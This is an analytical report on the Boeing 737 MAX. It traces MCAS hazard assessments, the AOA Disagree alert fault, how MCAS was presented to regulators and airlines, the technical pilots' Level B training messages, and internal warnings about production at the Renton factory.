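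The March 2016 redesign weakened this argument. At low speed, a single activation could now move the stabilizer almost as far as it had moved in the trial. At high speed, where the trial had ended in an overspeed, the limit for a single activation stayed at 0.65 degrees, but repeated activations could move the stabilizer further. According to a Seattle Times article cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Indonesian investigators working in a simulator after the Lion Air crash found the control column "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

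A false reading could now trigger MCAS in normal flight, so the factor of a thousand no longer supported using one sensor. The case for one sensor then rested on the "major" rating in the normal envelope. Boeing had some evidence for that rating, including the low-speed test in which its pilots rated a three-degree movement as minor. But the engineers wrote in the coordination sheet that wind-up turns were the only condition in which they had assessed a runaway that continues until the pilot reacts, so the failure most sensitive to reaction time had no rating for normal flight.

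### Six versions of the coordination sheet

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the ten-second result in six versions of the coordination sheet over nearly three years. Engineers reopened the document each time for a different reason:

| Version | Date | Main reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| B | 8 July 2015 | Updated requirements and hazard assessments |
| C | 19 October 2015 | Requirements based on predicted flight characteristics |
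| D | 30 March 2016 | Extension of MCAS to low speeds and ordinary G-forces |
| E | 5 July 2016 | Higher angle of attack for activation |
| F | 20 December 2017 | Changes for two other MAX models, the 737-7 and 737-10 |
| G | 11 June 2018 | Changes after flight tests of the 737-7 |

The paragraph on the trial hardly changed. It gave the "typical" reaction time as about four seconds. It described the failure as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork", but catastrophic if the reaction took more than ten seconds.

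Version D is dated the same day as the meeting that approved the redesign. On one page, the engineers struck out the old limit of 0.65 degrees and wrote in 2.5 degrees for low speeds. On another, they stated that they had revisited the hazard assessments and that no classification had changed. Their reason was that recovery at high speed determined the rating and the larger movement applied only at low speed. They did not discuss whether a pilot who reacted slowly now faced a greater danger.

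Version E contains the fix that participants in the 22 June 2016 meeting had called easy. Engineers checked it with a pilot in a simulator on 30 June. The ten-second result stayed in the document, and the fix did not address it.

Boeing seems to have copied some of the text from version to version without much thought. In 2016 the engineers wrote that a lower speed in one of the dive tests would have reduced the hazard rating, and that this was "to be verified in future cab sessions" (simulator sessions). The same sentence appears in the June 2018 version, when the MAX had been carrying passengers for a year. Boeing may have run those sessions and failed to update the text, but the copying still shows that a finding could stay in the file for years without anyone having to resolve it.

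The condition attached to the hazardous rating also became harder to meet. In 2012 the engineer had asked about pilots who had been trained in MCAS or knew about it, but by 2018 Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The coordination sheet refers only to training in recognizing a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing could answer that every 737 pilot learns to stop one and does not need to know its cause. That answer depends on a false MCAS activation looking like a runaway to the crew.

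At least four ARs prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these sheets. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the trial, and Boeing's lawyers said in February 2020 that the company could find no record of sharing any of the six versions with the agency. Boeing could have told the FAA in an unrecorded conversation, but when DeFazio asked FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson whether the agency had known of the ten-second response when it issued its emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, Dickson did not answer directly. Boeing's two most senior MAX managers said they had not known of the ten-second response.

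CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* notes that the FAA did not require Boeing to disclose the result. An AR who thought the hazardous rating was sound would have had little reason to report one slow run that colleagues had already considered, but without a report the FAA had no chance to disagree.

Dickson also wrote in his answer to DeFazio that the FAA had known during certification that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots train to handle. The FAA did not need a simulator to learn that any runaway can destroy an aircraft if the crew does nothing. But the pilot in the simulator did try to stop the runaway, and was too late. The result was evidence about how reliably trained pilots perform the procedure, and Boeing's safety case depended on that reliability.

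### Where the four seconds came from

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces the four-second assumption to an FAA advisory circular on flight guidance systems. Aviation Week reports that the requirements Boeing based on the assumption also followed accepted certification standards.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies behind the guidance, so it could not tell what the FAA had based its figures on. It also warned that the guidance's three-second reaction time "may not be appropriate".

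Requiring every test pilot to wait the same number of seconds before acting lets regulators compare aircraft and prevents a manufacturer from passing by using an unusually quick pilot. But that delay does not show how long airline crews will take to react. Boeing also needed it to be a realistic estimate of their reaction time, because its decision to omit a second sensor depended on crews reacting in time.

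In the trial, one of the two pilots in the email reacted within the assumed time, and the other took at least two and a half times that long. Two pilots are far too few to show how common slow reactions are, so the result neither proved that many crews would fail nor gave Boeing reason to be confident that nearly all would succeed.

That kind of confidence would have required a great deal of evidence. In the earlier illustration, a vane reads falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours. If a slow reaction is fatal and one crew in a hundred is slow, a fatal combination occurs once in ten million flight hours, a hundred times more often than the limit for catastrophic failures. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be slow. Boeing could not have shown this with a few simulator sessions, even if all of them had gone well. The single-failure rule avoids this problem by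 requiring a design that does not depend on such an estimate.

The National Transportation Safety Board objected that the certification rules already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, the action the crew would need to take and how easily it could detect the fault, and that a reaction time from a simulator without those warnings did not cover all of this. The board also cited a principle that industry experts generally accept, that designers should limit the consequences of any human error. By that standard, the ten-second run mattered because it showed that a delay of a few seconds could be fatal, whatever the average pilot did.

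### How the AOA Disagree alert stopped working

The coordination sheet also required the aircraft to alert the crew to MCAS failures. Boeing met this requirement by lighting the existing SPEED TRIM caution light when the system detected a failure. The system did not detect sensor readings that were false but plausible. The MAX was also supposed to have an AOA Disagree alert, which would appear on the pilots' main displays when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

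The alert became standard on the 737 NG in 2006, after an airline asked for it. Since 1999, Boeing had also sold the AOA indicator, a separate dial showing the angle of attack, as an option. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software to Boeing's specifications. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used the supplier's records to reconstruct how the standard alert came to depend on the optional dial:

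1. In January 2014, a joint review by Boeing and Collins produced a Boeing requirement that tied the alert to the dial.
2. In June 2014, Collins noticed that the detailed requirements did not address the link, and asked Boeing to clarify.
3. In November 2014, Boeing answered that the alert should not depend on the dial. Collins delivered software on that basis in January and April 2015.
4. In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault. The alert could appear together with the "AOA Fail Flag", which means that one side has no valid sensor data. Comparing invalid data with the other sensor makes no sense.
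5. On 14 July 2015, Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on display before it showed the alert. On an aircraft without the dial, the alert could no longer appear.
6. Boeing retested the software, found the Fail Flag problem resolved and closed the report on 29 July.

Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the side effect. The new software would have worked properly on a display with the dial, so someone testing the Fail Flag could easily have missed the side effect.

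Boeing later told the FAA that the supplier had not implemented its requirements correctly, and in May 2019 it publicly blamed the supplier's software. The statement to the FAA is accurate but incomplete. The July change did contradict the November 2014 instruction, but Boeing had asked for the link in January 2014, and it tested and accepted the software that restored the link. Boeing and the supplier appear to share responsibility for the original error, but the later decisions were Boeing's.

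### The decision to wait until 2020

Boeing found the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and opened a new problem report to Collins on 10 August. Boeing dates the discovery to October 2017 in slides that the House Transportation Committee printed, but the report's date makes August more reliable.

Systems engineers, pilots, crew operations specialists and an authorized representative reviewed the missing alert. They concluded that its absence did not reduce safety, so Boeing could wait for the next planned software update, due with the MAX 10 in 2020. Boeing recorded the decision in a certification summary in September and confirmed it to Collins on 7 November.

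The FAA did not know of the decision. Daniel Elwell, then its acting administrator, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in July 2019 that the safety rules did not require an AOA Disagree message, but that once Boeing had made it part of the approved design, every MAX it built had to have one that worked. Finding the fault harmless therefore did not make the aircraft conform to their approved design.

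Employees considered telling customers about the fault. The August problem report included a note to explain how Boeing would communicate the fault to operators. On 5 October 2017, one employee wrote to a colleague that Boeing still needed a bulletin to let pilots "know what they may be missing". The colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, a notice to airlines about problems in service, arguing that the fault was not a safety issue and that crews had no procedure to follow for a missing alert. Boeing drafted the digest but never sent it. At the October 2019 hearing, Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for airliners, said he was "not sure why we didn't notify the customers".

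Choosing a digest over a bulletin was defensible if the fault really had no effect on safety, but sending neither is much harder to defend, since a short notice would have taken Boeing little effort. Boeing also kept giving customers wrong information. The manual it supplied to Lion Air, dated 16 August 2018, pictured the alert and explained when it would appear, even though Boeing had learned a year earlier that it would not appear on aircraft like Lion Air's.

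Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018. More than 80 percent had no dial, so about 200 were flying without a working alert. The committee's timeline states that Boeing had "knowingly delivered" an estimated 200 such aircraft. That figure is a little too high because it includes aircraft delivered before Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, though most deliveries came after that.

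### Whether the missing alert mattered

Boeing has maintained that the alert gave crews "supplemental information" that was not necessary for safe flight. Pilots had no action to take when it appeared. They did have procedures for two other alerts, which show that the airspeed or altitude readings disagree. Those alerts worked whether or not the aircraft had the dial. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety board concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue. In February 2019, the FAA told Boeing that the agency's review board had found no unsafe condition.

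This argument is strong on what pilots needed to do in the air but weaker on what the alert was for. In slides printed by the House Transportation Committee, Boeing explained that the airline had originally asked for the alert to help mechanics trace faults. Such a message is most useful when a fault persists from one flight to the next.

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that was off by 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed to trigger the AOA Disagree alert. On the next flight, the crew saw airspeed and altitude alerts, the stick shaker operated throughout, and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported a problem but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. The aircraft crashed on its next flight.

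The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts the missing alert as the third missed chance to find the bad sensor, after the repair shop's tests and the mechanics' installation check. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew lost valid information about their situation and could not have known that the alert was unavailable. Pilots who trusted the manual could have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed.

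A working alert might have changed nothing. It would not have stopped MCAS or warned pilots that a false reading could make the stabilizer move. Mechanics already had reports of disagreeing airspeed and altitude, and Boeing's fault-finding instructions for those alerts began by checking the same system for stored maintenance messages. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the dial either, but its aircraft had no comparable earlier flight on which an alert could have led mechanics to the sensor. The alert was therefore most likely to have helped on the night in Jakarta, when a message naming the angle of attack could have directed the mechanics to a part their colleagues had just replaced.

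Boeing told the committee that the alert "would help in understanding flight deck effects" of an undetected sensor failure. That is compatible with its view that the alert was not essential, but it is also a good reason to tell airlines that they did not have it.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing decided to correct the software without waiting for the MAX 10. It sent Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the corrected software on 25 February 2019. Boeing delivered one aircraft with the new software before the FAA grounded the MAX in March.

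## Meeting minutes and technical pilots' messages about what to tell regulators and pilots

Most of the engineers' questions and test results stayed inside Boeing. Other employees had to decide how to describe MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators, airlines and pilots. Their notes, emails and chats from 2013 to 2018 contain few technical warnings, but they show why some employees preferred certain descriptions of the software. They also suggest that the pilot who dealt with the FAA on training may not have known how MCAS had changed.

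### The "buzzword" entry of May 2013

On 4 May 2013, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open design and risk issues. One was how to keep pilots' training within Level B. The threats he listed to that goal included a change to the autopilot "driven by the addition of MCAS to the flight controls system". He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B.

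On 21 May, an employee opened an item titled "MCAS/Speed Trim" in the database Boeing used to track open items and compliance. According to the entry, the problem was that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals, training and maintenance manuals would have to change. It recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

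The 737 already had Speed Trim, which automatically moves the stabilizer to help keep the aircraft at a steady speed when a pilot is flying by hand. MCAS was part of the same system, so calling it an addition to Speed Trim was technically true. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, not to trim the aircraft.

A group of employees discussed the item, and on 7 June one of them emailed a summary. "If we emphasize MCAS is a new function," the employee wrote, "there may be greater certification and training impact." The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function externally as an addition to Speed Trim. It would match its technical presentation to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to that description, and would ask an AR in the autoflight group whether the strategy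 was acceptable.

The AR agreed. According to the summary, Boeing could now keep the name "while not driving additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions". Boeing closed the item on 27 June.

An AR could reasonably have confirmed that the description was technically correct. But the group had chosen that wording partly to avoid more certification work, and the AR was supposed to represent the agency that would have required that work. The committee does not quote the AR's reasons, so it is unclear whether the AR considered this conflict or only checked the description's accuracy.

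### Boeing's reply

Boeing replied in a letter to the committee on 3 September 2020. It said its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, using its name and expressly calling it "new". On the 2013 discussion, Boeing argued that the team had recommended keeping the name and that its manager had agreed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure objected that this was only half of the recommendation. The other half was to describe MCAS externally as part of an older function, and the authorized representative and the manager seem to have accepted that too. In written answers after the October 2019 hearing, Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, still called MCAS "an extension of the pre-existing Speed Trim function".

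Boeing is right that it did not keep the name MCAS secret. In July 2014, a year after the plan, two of its employees gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS. The slides explained that MCAS automatically moved the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack passed a trigger point, that it worked near a stall, and that the trim wheel would move a little. They gave a fair description of MCAS before the redesign. Southwest did not pass this information on to its MAX pilots.

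The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. As a result, FAA engineers did not examine it closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system, and that the paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

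It is much harder to show that the 2013 plan caused this. No senior managers attended the discussion, and Teal said he did not know of it. MCAS was also still in its weaker form, and FAA engineers might have given it little attention whatever Boeing called it. The notes are better evidence of motive, because they show that some employees saw extra certification and training as costs to avoid before anyone had decided whether MCAS needed them.

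The label may also have affected pilots. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS could have mistaken it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. Pilots are used to seeing Speed Trim turn the trim wheel, so the movement alone might not have alarmed them.

### The MCAS light

Boeing also considered giving MCAS its own warning light. A design memo of 8 November 2012 included a mock-up of the light on the flight control panel. Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for airliners, later said Boeing had dropped the idea in favor of the existing Speed Trim light.

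Employees were still discussing the question in May 2014. According to an email summarizing a meeting of pilots and flight-control staff, an MCAS failure was minor if the aircraft alerted the crew and major if it did not. The sender asked whether Boeing could do without an alert: "after all, what would the crew do?" The sender also raised the possibility of using the Speed Trim light, but added that the Speed Trim system was "not all that reliable".

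The proposed light would not have warned the crew in either crash, because it was meant to come on when MCAS failed to activate, and on both flights MCAS activated when it should not have. But a light labeled "MCAS" would have shown every MAX pilot that the system existed, and would have made it hard for Boeing to leave the system out of the manual.

### The technical pilots and Level B

Mark Forkner was a 737 technical pilot from 2011 and chief technical pilot from 2015 until he left Boeing in July 2018. Technical pilots worked on manuals and training, and dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA office that set training levels. Test pilots fly new aircraft to find out how they behave, and technical pilots depended on them and on engineers for that information. News reports and members of Congress have sometimes mistakenly called Forkner a test pilot.

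Forkner treated Level B training as fixed long before the FAA decided on it. In a September 2013 presentation, he listed it among the "Ground Rules" for the MAX. In March 2014, Boeing's sales staff showed Ethiopian Airlines slides promising that training would be "limited to Level B Training only", with a small note that this was pending certification.

In a July 2014 exchange with a colleague about checklists they were working on, Forkner wanted to take the path "with the least risk to Level B". He suggested that Boeing "sell" a trim technique as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". The colleague replied that it was no longer very intuitive for younger pilots or for those who relied too much on automation. "Probably true," Forkner answered, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

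The colleague's doubt was relevant to MCAS, although the exchange was not about it. Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots trimming correctly and quickly without special training. The colleague doubted that some pilots had a basic trim skill, and the future chief technical pilot accepted the point but still gave priority to the training goal.

Forkner also feared for his own position, and wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In February 2015 he asked Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, to intervene with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which would not give even a preliminary view before tests in late 2016. In November 2015 he wrote that failing to get Level B for the Roll Command Alerting System, another new feature, would be "a planet-killer for the MAX".

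After a briefing in May 2015, Forkner wrote to a colleague that the FAA officials had followed the technical material like "dogs watching TV", and that he had not understood it either. His admission may be more important than the insult, which became notorious, because he was responsible for explaining to those officials how the MAX differed from the older 737.

### 30 March 2016

At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the MAX's leaders met in Everett and approved the redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds. At 11:16 a.m., Forkner emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group under the subject line "MCAS lives in both FCCs" (flight control computers). He asked permission to remove MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual (FCOM) and from training material.

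Forkner's stated reasons were that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning pilots would not notice it working, and that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

The timing of MCAS's removal from the manual looks incriminating. At the House Transportation Committee's hearing in October 2019, Representative Peter DeFazio argued that MCAS had been in the first version of the manual, when it was "relatively benign", and was removed when it became "a radical system".

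In their final report a year later, the committee's staff were more careful, writing that they could not establish whether Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote to the FAA. They had been unable to interview him. Leverkuhn said he had not known of the request. Teal was asked four questions about it and said each time that he did not recall. Both thought someone should have told Forkner and his team about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had.

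The timing may have been a coincidence. Forkner had wanted to protect Level B for years, and the FAA was due to evaluate training that summer, so he had a reason to send the request whether or not the leaders met that morning. Boeing's internal description of the change may also have kept him from understanding it. Two days later, a manager in the group responsible for MCAS described the update as covering "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics". Someone who heard only that summary would not have learned that MCAS could now activate shortly after takeoff.

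Either Forkner knew of the redesign and gave the FAA a reason he knew was out of date, or Boeing had changed a flight-control system without making sure that the person describing it to the regulator knew.

After the redesign, Forkner's description of MCAS was still roughly right if the sensors worked, but wrong if one failed. The failure case was more important because pilots need manuals most when something has failed. At the October 2019 hearing, Muilenburg and Hamilton acknowledged that MCAS had activated within the normal envelope on the accident flights, as Gates, Kamb and Miletich reported in *Newly public Boeing documents cite 'catastrophic' 737 scenario*.

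Muilenburg told the hearing that Boeing left MCAS out because it wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". The House committee replied that the reason given in the 2013 notes was cost. Boeing could have had both reasons. Manuals do become less useful if they explain every function, and pilots have little need to read about a system they will never notice. But this argument only works if pilots do not have to deal with the system's failures, and Boeing was relying on them to stop MCAS within seconds.

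When the FAA provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, Forkner emailed the news to 40 colleagues with five exclamation marks in the subject line. One colleague asked whether a pilot could stay away from the older 737 for 30 years and still "jump into a MAX", and added, "LOVE IT!" In September, Boeing gave Forkner's team and the training developers a company award for their work on the course.

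### The chat of November 2016

Around November 2016, Forkner and a colleague exchanged instant messages about how MCAS had behaved in a simulator. The messages, which can be read in two ways, became public in October 2019, and prosecutors made them central to their case against Forkner.

On the first reading, Forkner had just discovered that MCAS worked at low speeds. The *Victims Families Proffer* (2022), a court filing by relatives of people who died in the crashes, describes this episode under the heading "Shocker Alert" and states that the two men had discovered the wider scope of MCAS. Justice Department prosecutors took the same view, dating Forkner's discovery of an important change to around November 2016, according to TAG24's *Boeing’s former chief tech pilot on 737 Max indicted on fraud charges*. CBS News reports that, according to court documents, he never shared it with the FAA.

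Aviation Today (2021) reports that the change extended MCAS's speed range down to Mach 0.2. Near sea level that is about 130 knots, close to a 737's landing speed, so MCAS was no longer limited to unusually fast flight. The Aircraft Evaluation Group was still working from the original description.

On the second reading, Forkner was complaining about a malfunctioning simulator. Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), slides by Forkner's defense lawyers, records his position that he did not learn of the March 2016 change and argues that the FAA knew of it. If Forkner still believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, he would naturally have assumed that low-speed activation in a simulator was a fault.

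Even the chat's strongest language, the word "egregious," fits both readings. AVweb's *Boeing Max Test Pilot Faces Indictment Alleging MCAS Deception* applies it to the changes to MCAS that Forkner had found, while on the defense's account it would describe the simulator's behavior.

The first reading is supported by the fact that MCAS had changed in the way Forkner allegedly discovered. The second is plausible because Boeing's MAX simulators had many faults, as other employees' messages from 2018 show. Both readings could be partly true, since a simulator could have exaggerated what MCAS did while correctly showing that it activated at low speed.

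Whether Forkner was honest depends on what he believed when the conversation ended. If he understood that low-speed activation was part of the design, he had reason to correct what he had told the FAA in March, but he had nothing to correct if he thought engineers would fix the simulator. A jury acquitted him of all charges in March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, but it does not establish what he believed.

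Both readings reflect badly on Boeing's communication. More than seven months after the leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot either learned of it by chance in a simulator or still did not know. DeFazio made a similar point when the chat came out. He said in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Blasts Boeing about Newly-Revealed Messages* (2019) that Boeing had withheld damning information from the FAA, but that the problem was a failure of safety culture and "not about one employee".

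### "Delete MCAS"

On 17 January 2017, Forkner emailed the Aircraft Evaluation Group again, this time asking for changes to the differences tables. These tables list how the MAX differs from the older 737 and what training each difference requires. The Department of Justice (2021) quoted the email in its charge against Boeing: "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it". As in March, his reason was that MCAS worked "way outside the normal operating envelope".

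The word "recall" shows that Forkner was reminding the official of an earlier agreement. To that extent the email is routine, since it only aligned the tables with a decision the FAA had already made.

But the November chat came between the two requests. If Forkner had learned of the wider MCAS in November, then in January he knowingly repeated a description that was no longer true; otherwise, he repeated an honest mistake. Because the email is consistent with both possibilities, it cannot be used to establish what the chat meant.

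In either case, an airline that followed the official documents had no reason to teach its pilots about MCAS. Airlines use the FAA's report on training differences to plan their courses, and MCAS no longer appeared in the tables or the manual.

### Talking regulators and airlines out of simulators

The FAA's decision mainly affected US airlines. Foreign regulators could still require more training, and any airline could choose to provide it. In a 2016 email to an FAA official, Forkner joked about "jedi-mind tricking regulators" in other countries into accepting the same training.

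Forkner's joke is in poor taste, but he made it to an FAA official, so it is weak evidence of a plot to deceive the FAA and better evidence of how comfortable he felt with the people who regulated his work. He also seems to have seen getting other authorities to accept the training as a matter of persuasion, although their job was to judge for themselves whether it was enough.

In March 2017, when a customer in Boeing's Africa and Caribbean sales region asked about training costs, Forkner told the sales director to insist that pilots moving from the older 737 would need no simulator training. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote of a simulator requirement, adding that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose one.

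In June 2017, Forkner wrote to an airline that was considering a three-hour simulator session for its pilots. He said there was "absolutely no reason" for the session and that requiring it would be "quite burdensome to your operation". He claimed that the only procedural difference after engine start was that the landing gear handle on the MAX had no OFF position.

The unnamed airline in the published emails was probably Lion Air. In a chat on 5 June, the day of one of the emails and sixteen months before Flight 610 crashed, Forkner complained that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, "maybe because of their own stupidity". He said he was "scrambling to figure out how to unscrew this now".

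Simulator sessions might not have prevented the crash. MCAS was not in the training material, so instructors would have had no reason to simulate its failure. A session could still have given pilots practice with a runaway stabilizer, though an ordinary runaway looks different from what the crew faced. The stronger criticism is that when an airline was unsure what training its pilots needed, Boeing reassured it without mentioning MCAS, the one new system that could push the nose down by itself.

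In December 2017, Forkner told a colleague in a chat that he had made a foreign airline "feel stupid" for asking about extra training. He wrote that he had "jedi mind tricked" its staff and that Boeing should pay him $1,000 for every such call because he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure condemned the language but attributed the hard selling to an implied message from management, which had built the MAX's marketing around avoiding simulator training. Boeing's 2016 award to the technical pilots for the training result partly supports this explanation.

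Boeing changed its position on 7 January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service.

### The messages released in January 2020

Two days later, Boeing made public roughly 150 pages of employees' emails and chats, according to Aviation Week's *House Lawmakers Assail Boeing Following Latest Email Dump*. They included the June 2013 summary and many of Forkner's emails about training. Fortune (2019) had reported in December, citing an unnamed source, that the pilot who wrote the 2016 messages had also written at least some of the new ones.

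In the most widely quoted message, an employee whose name Boeing withheld wrote that the MAX was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Good Morning America reports that the employee had just been complaining about the flight management computer. That computer handles navigation and performance calculations. The remark shows contempt for the program and its managers, but it was not a warning about MCAS, which ran on the flight control computers.

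Many of the other messages concerned the flight simulators that Boeing was preparing for airline training. The FAA sets standards for such simulators and assesses whether they meet them. Staff log each fault in a discrepancy report and have to resolve enough of them for the simulator to qualify. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted complaints from the first half of 2018, about a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft:

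- **February:** An employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the MAX simulator at London Gatwick. "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft?" the employee asked a colleague. Both said no.
- **March:** An employee called the number of faults "a bloody joke" and worried that managers did not understand the liability Boeing was taking on.
- **April:** Another blamed a poor plan to which the employee had "objected to repeatedly since day 1", because the schedule left no time to correct faults. In a separate chat, an employee noted that a simulator was pitching a colleague into a stall, a fault that staff had been trying to fix for more than six months.
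- **May:** An employee wrote that managers were "ploughing forward regardless of the danger" and did not see that a delay would cost less than pressing on.

The February question raised a serious concern about pilots who had trained on a faulty simulator, though readers can easily mistake it for a statement that employees would not let their families fly on the MAX. Pilots moving from the older 737 did not have to train on these simulators, so the faults mattered more for those who did use them, such as pilots new to the 737.

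The simulator staff were more clearly giving warnings than Forkner was. They named a problem, blamed the schedule for it, and in at least one case objected more than once. Forkner's messages are important because they show how an employee defended the training goal against people who questioned it, including a colleague who doubted pilots' skills and an airline that wanted more practice.

In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio’s Statement on Newly-Released Boeing Emails* (2020), DeFazio described the emails collectively as "incredibly damning" and said that Boeing's own employees had been "sounding alarms internally". The next day, he told reporters that pressure to keep training costs down had led Boeing to "deliberately conceal" MCAS from airlines and regulators. Eight months later, his committee's final report made the narrower claim that Boeing had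 played down MCAS. This fits the evidence better, since Boeing had mentioned MCAS by name to both the FAA and Southwest.

Boeing apologized for the messages and said their language did not reflect its values. It admitted that some of them raised questions about its dealings with the FAA over the simulators, but said these exchanges took place early in the simulators' service and that all its MAX simulators now worked effectively. The FAA found the tone and content of some messages disappointing but saw no new safety risks in them.

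In February 2020, Bloomberg reported that Boeing had placed three of Forkner's former co-workers on leave over the messages. The House committee confirmed that at least one of the three had shared in the 2016 award for the Level B course.

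## Complaints to managers, executives and the ethics office

Two employees took their concerns above their own working groups, while the simulator staff and technical pilots mostly complained to one another. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, asked the head of the 737 program to stop the production line. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the chief executive and the board. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in April 2019 about a safety feature that managers had rejected years earlier.

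Pierson warned about production, not MCAS. He did not help design the MAX and did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. Ewbank's group proposed its safety feature before the crashes, but he made his complaint about its rejection seven weeks after the second crash.

### The request to stop the line

In early 2018, suppliers fell behind on parts for the 737, and unfinished aircraft began to pile up at Renton. Pierson (2019) told Congress in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* that the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level. The share of aircraft leaving the assembly building on time often fell below 10 percent, and planned overtime more than doubled. Recorded quality problems rose by more than 30 percent, and many involved electrical wiring, including cut, pinched and chafed wires.

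Boeing still raised production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month in June 2018 and planned to reach 57 in 2019. The June increase was about 11 percent, so higher output alone probably does not explain the rise in quality problems.

Pierson worried about mistakes that were missing from Boeing's defect database because nobody had caught them. Employees were tired, and they were installing parts out of order because the parts had arrived late. Managers had also canceled the daily meetings where shifts shared information. According to The Herald's *Former Boeing manager in Renton warned about 737 Max problems*, Pierson said that some employees were doing jobs they had no training for.

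On Saturday 9 June 2018, Pierson bypassed several layers of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the 737 program's general manager. He counted 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading employees to get around established procedures, deliberately or not. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. He recommended stopping the production line so that employees could finish the aircraft outside before resuming work on those inside.

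Campbell replied early the next morning that quality came before schedule and that Boeing was trying to make sure people took time off. He did not respond to the proposal to stop the line.

The two men met on 18 July, after Pierson had asked again. Pierson testified that Campbell said of a shutdown, "We can't do that. I can't do that." When Pierson answered that the military stopped operations over lesser safety problems, Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." But Campbell promised to have staff collect overtime figures and to order an analysis of whether factory conditions had created risks that customers should know about.

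Pierson wrote down those promises in an email to Campbell the next day. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Campbell replied on 20 July that he was already taking action, but listed no specific measures. Pierson retired on 1 August, several years earlier than planned. As far as he knows, Boeing never acted on his recommendations, though he had little way of knowing after he left.

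Other employees described similar conditions. The committee cites a Seattle Times report that Renton was about 26,600 jobs behind schedule on 30 August 2018 and about 31,000 behind by the first week of September. Some employees worked nine weekends in a row. Some work groups also asked about pausing production, but managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price. Pierson was therefore right that the factory was in serious trouble, but this does not show that it was sending out unsafe aircraft.

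### From the chief executive to the board

On 15 August 2018, four weeks after Pierson had asked Campbell in person to stop the production line, Boeing delivered the aircraft that later crashed as Lion Air flight 610. After the crash, Pierson spent weeks calling Boeing's communications office, trying to reach the employees supporting the accident investigation. On 19 December he wrote to Muilenburg, the chief executive, and asked for help contacting them.

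A company lawyer called Pierson on 7 January 2019. Pierson identifies the caller as Michael Luttig, Boeing's general counsel, while the House committee names Padraic Fennelly, an assistant general counsel. On 21 January, Luttig told Pierson that every 737 in service had passed thorough inspections after production, and that Boeing had seen no issues with the rest of the fleet. Pierson proposed that a team of experts with no stake in the program review production data and interview employees.

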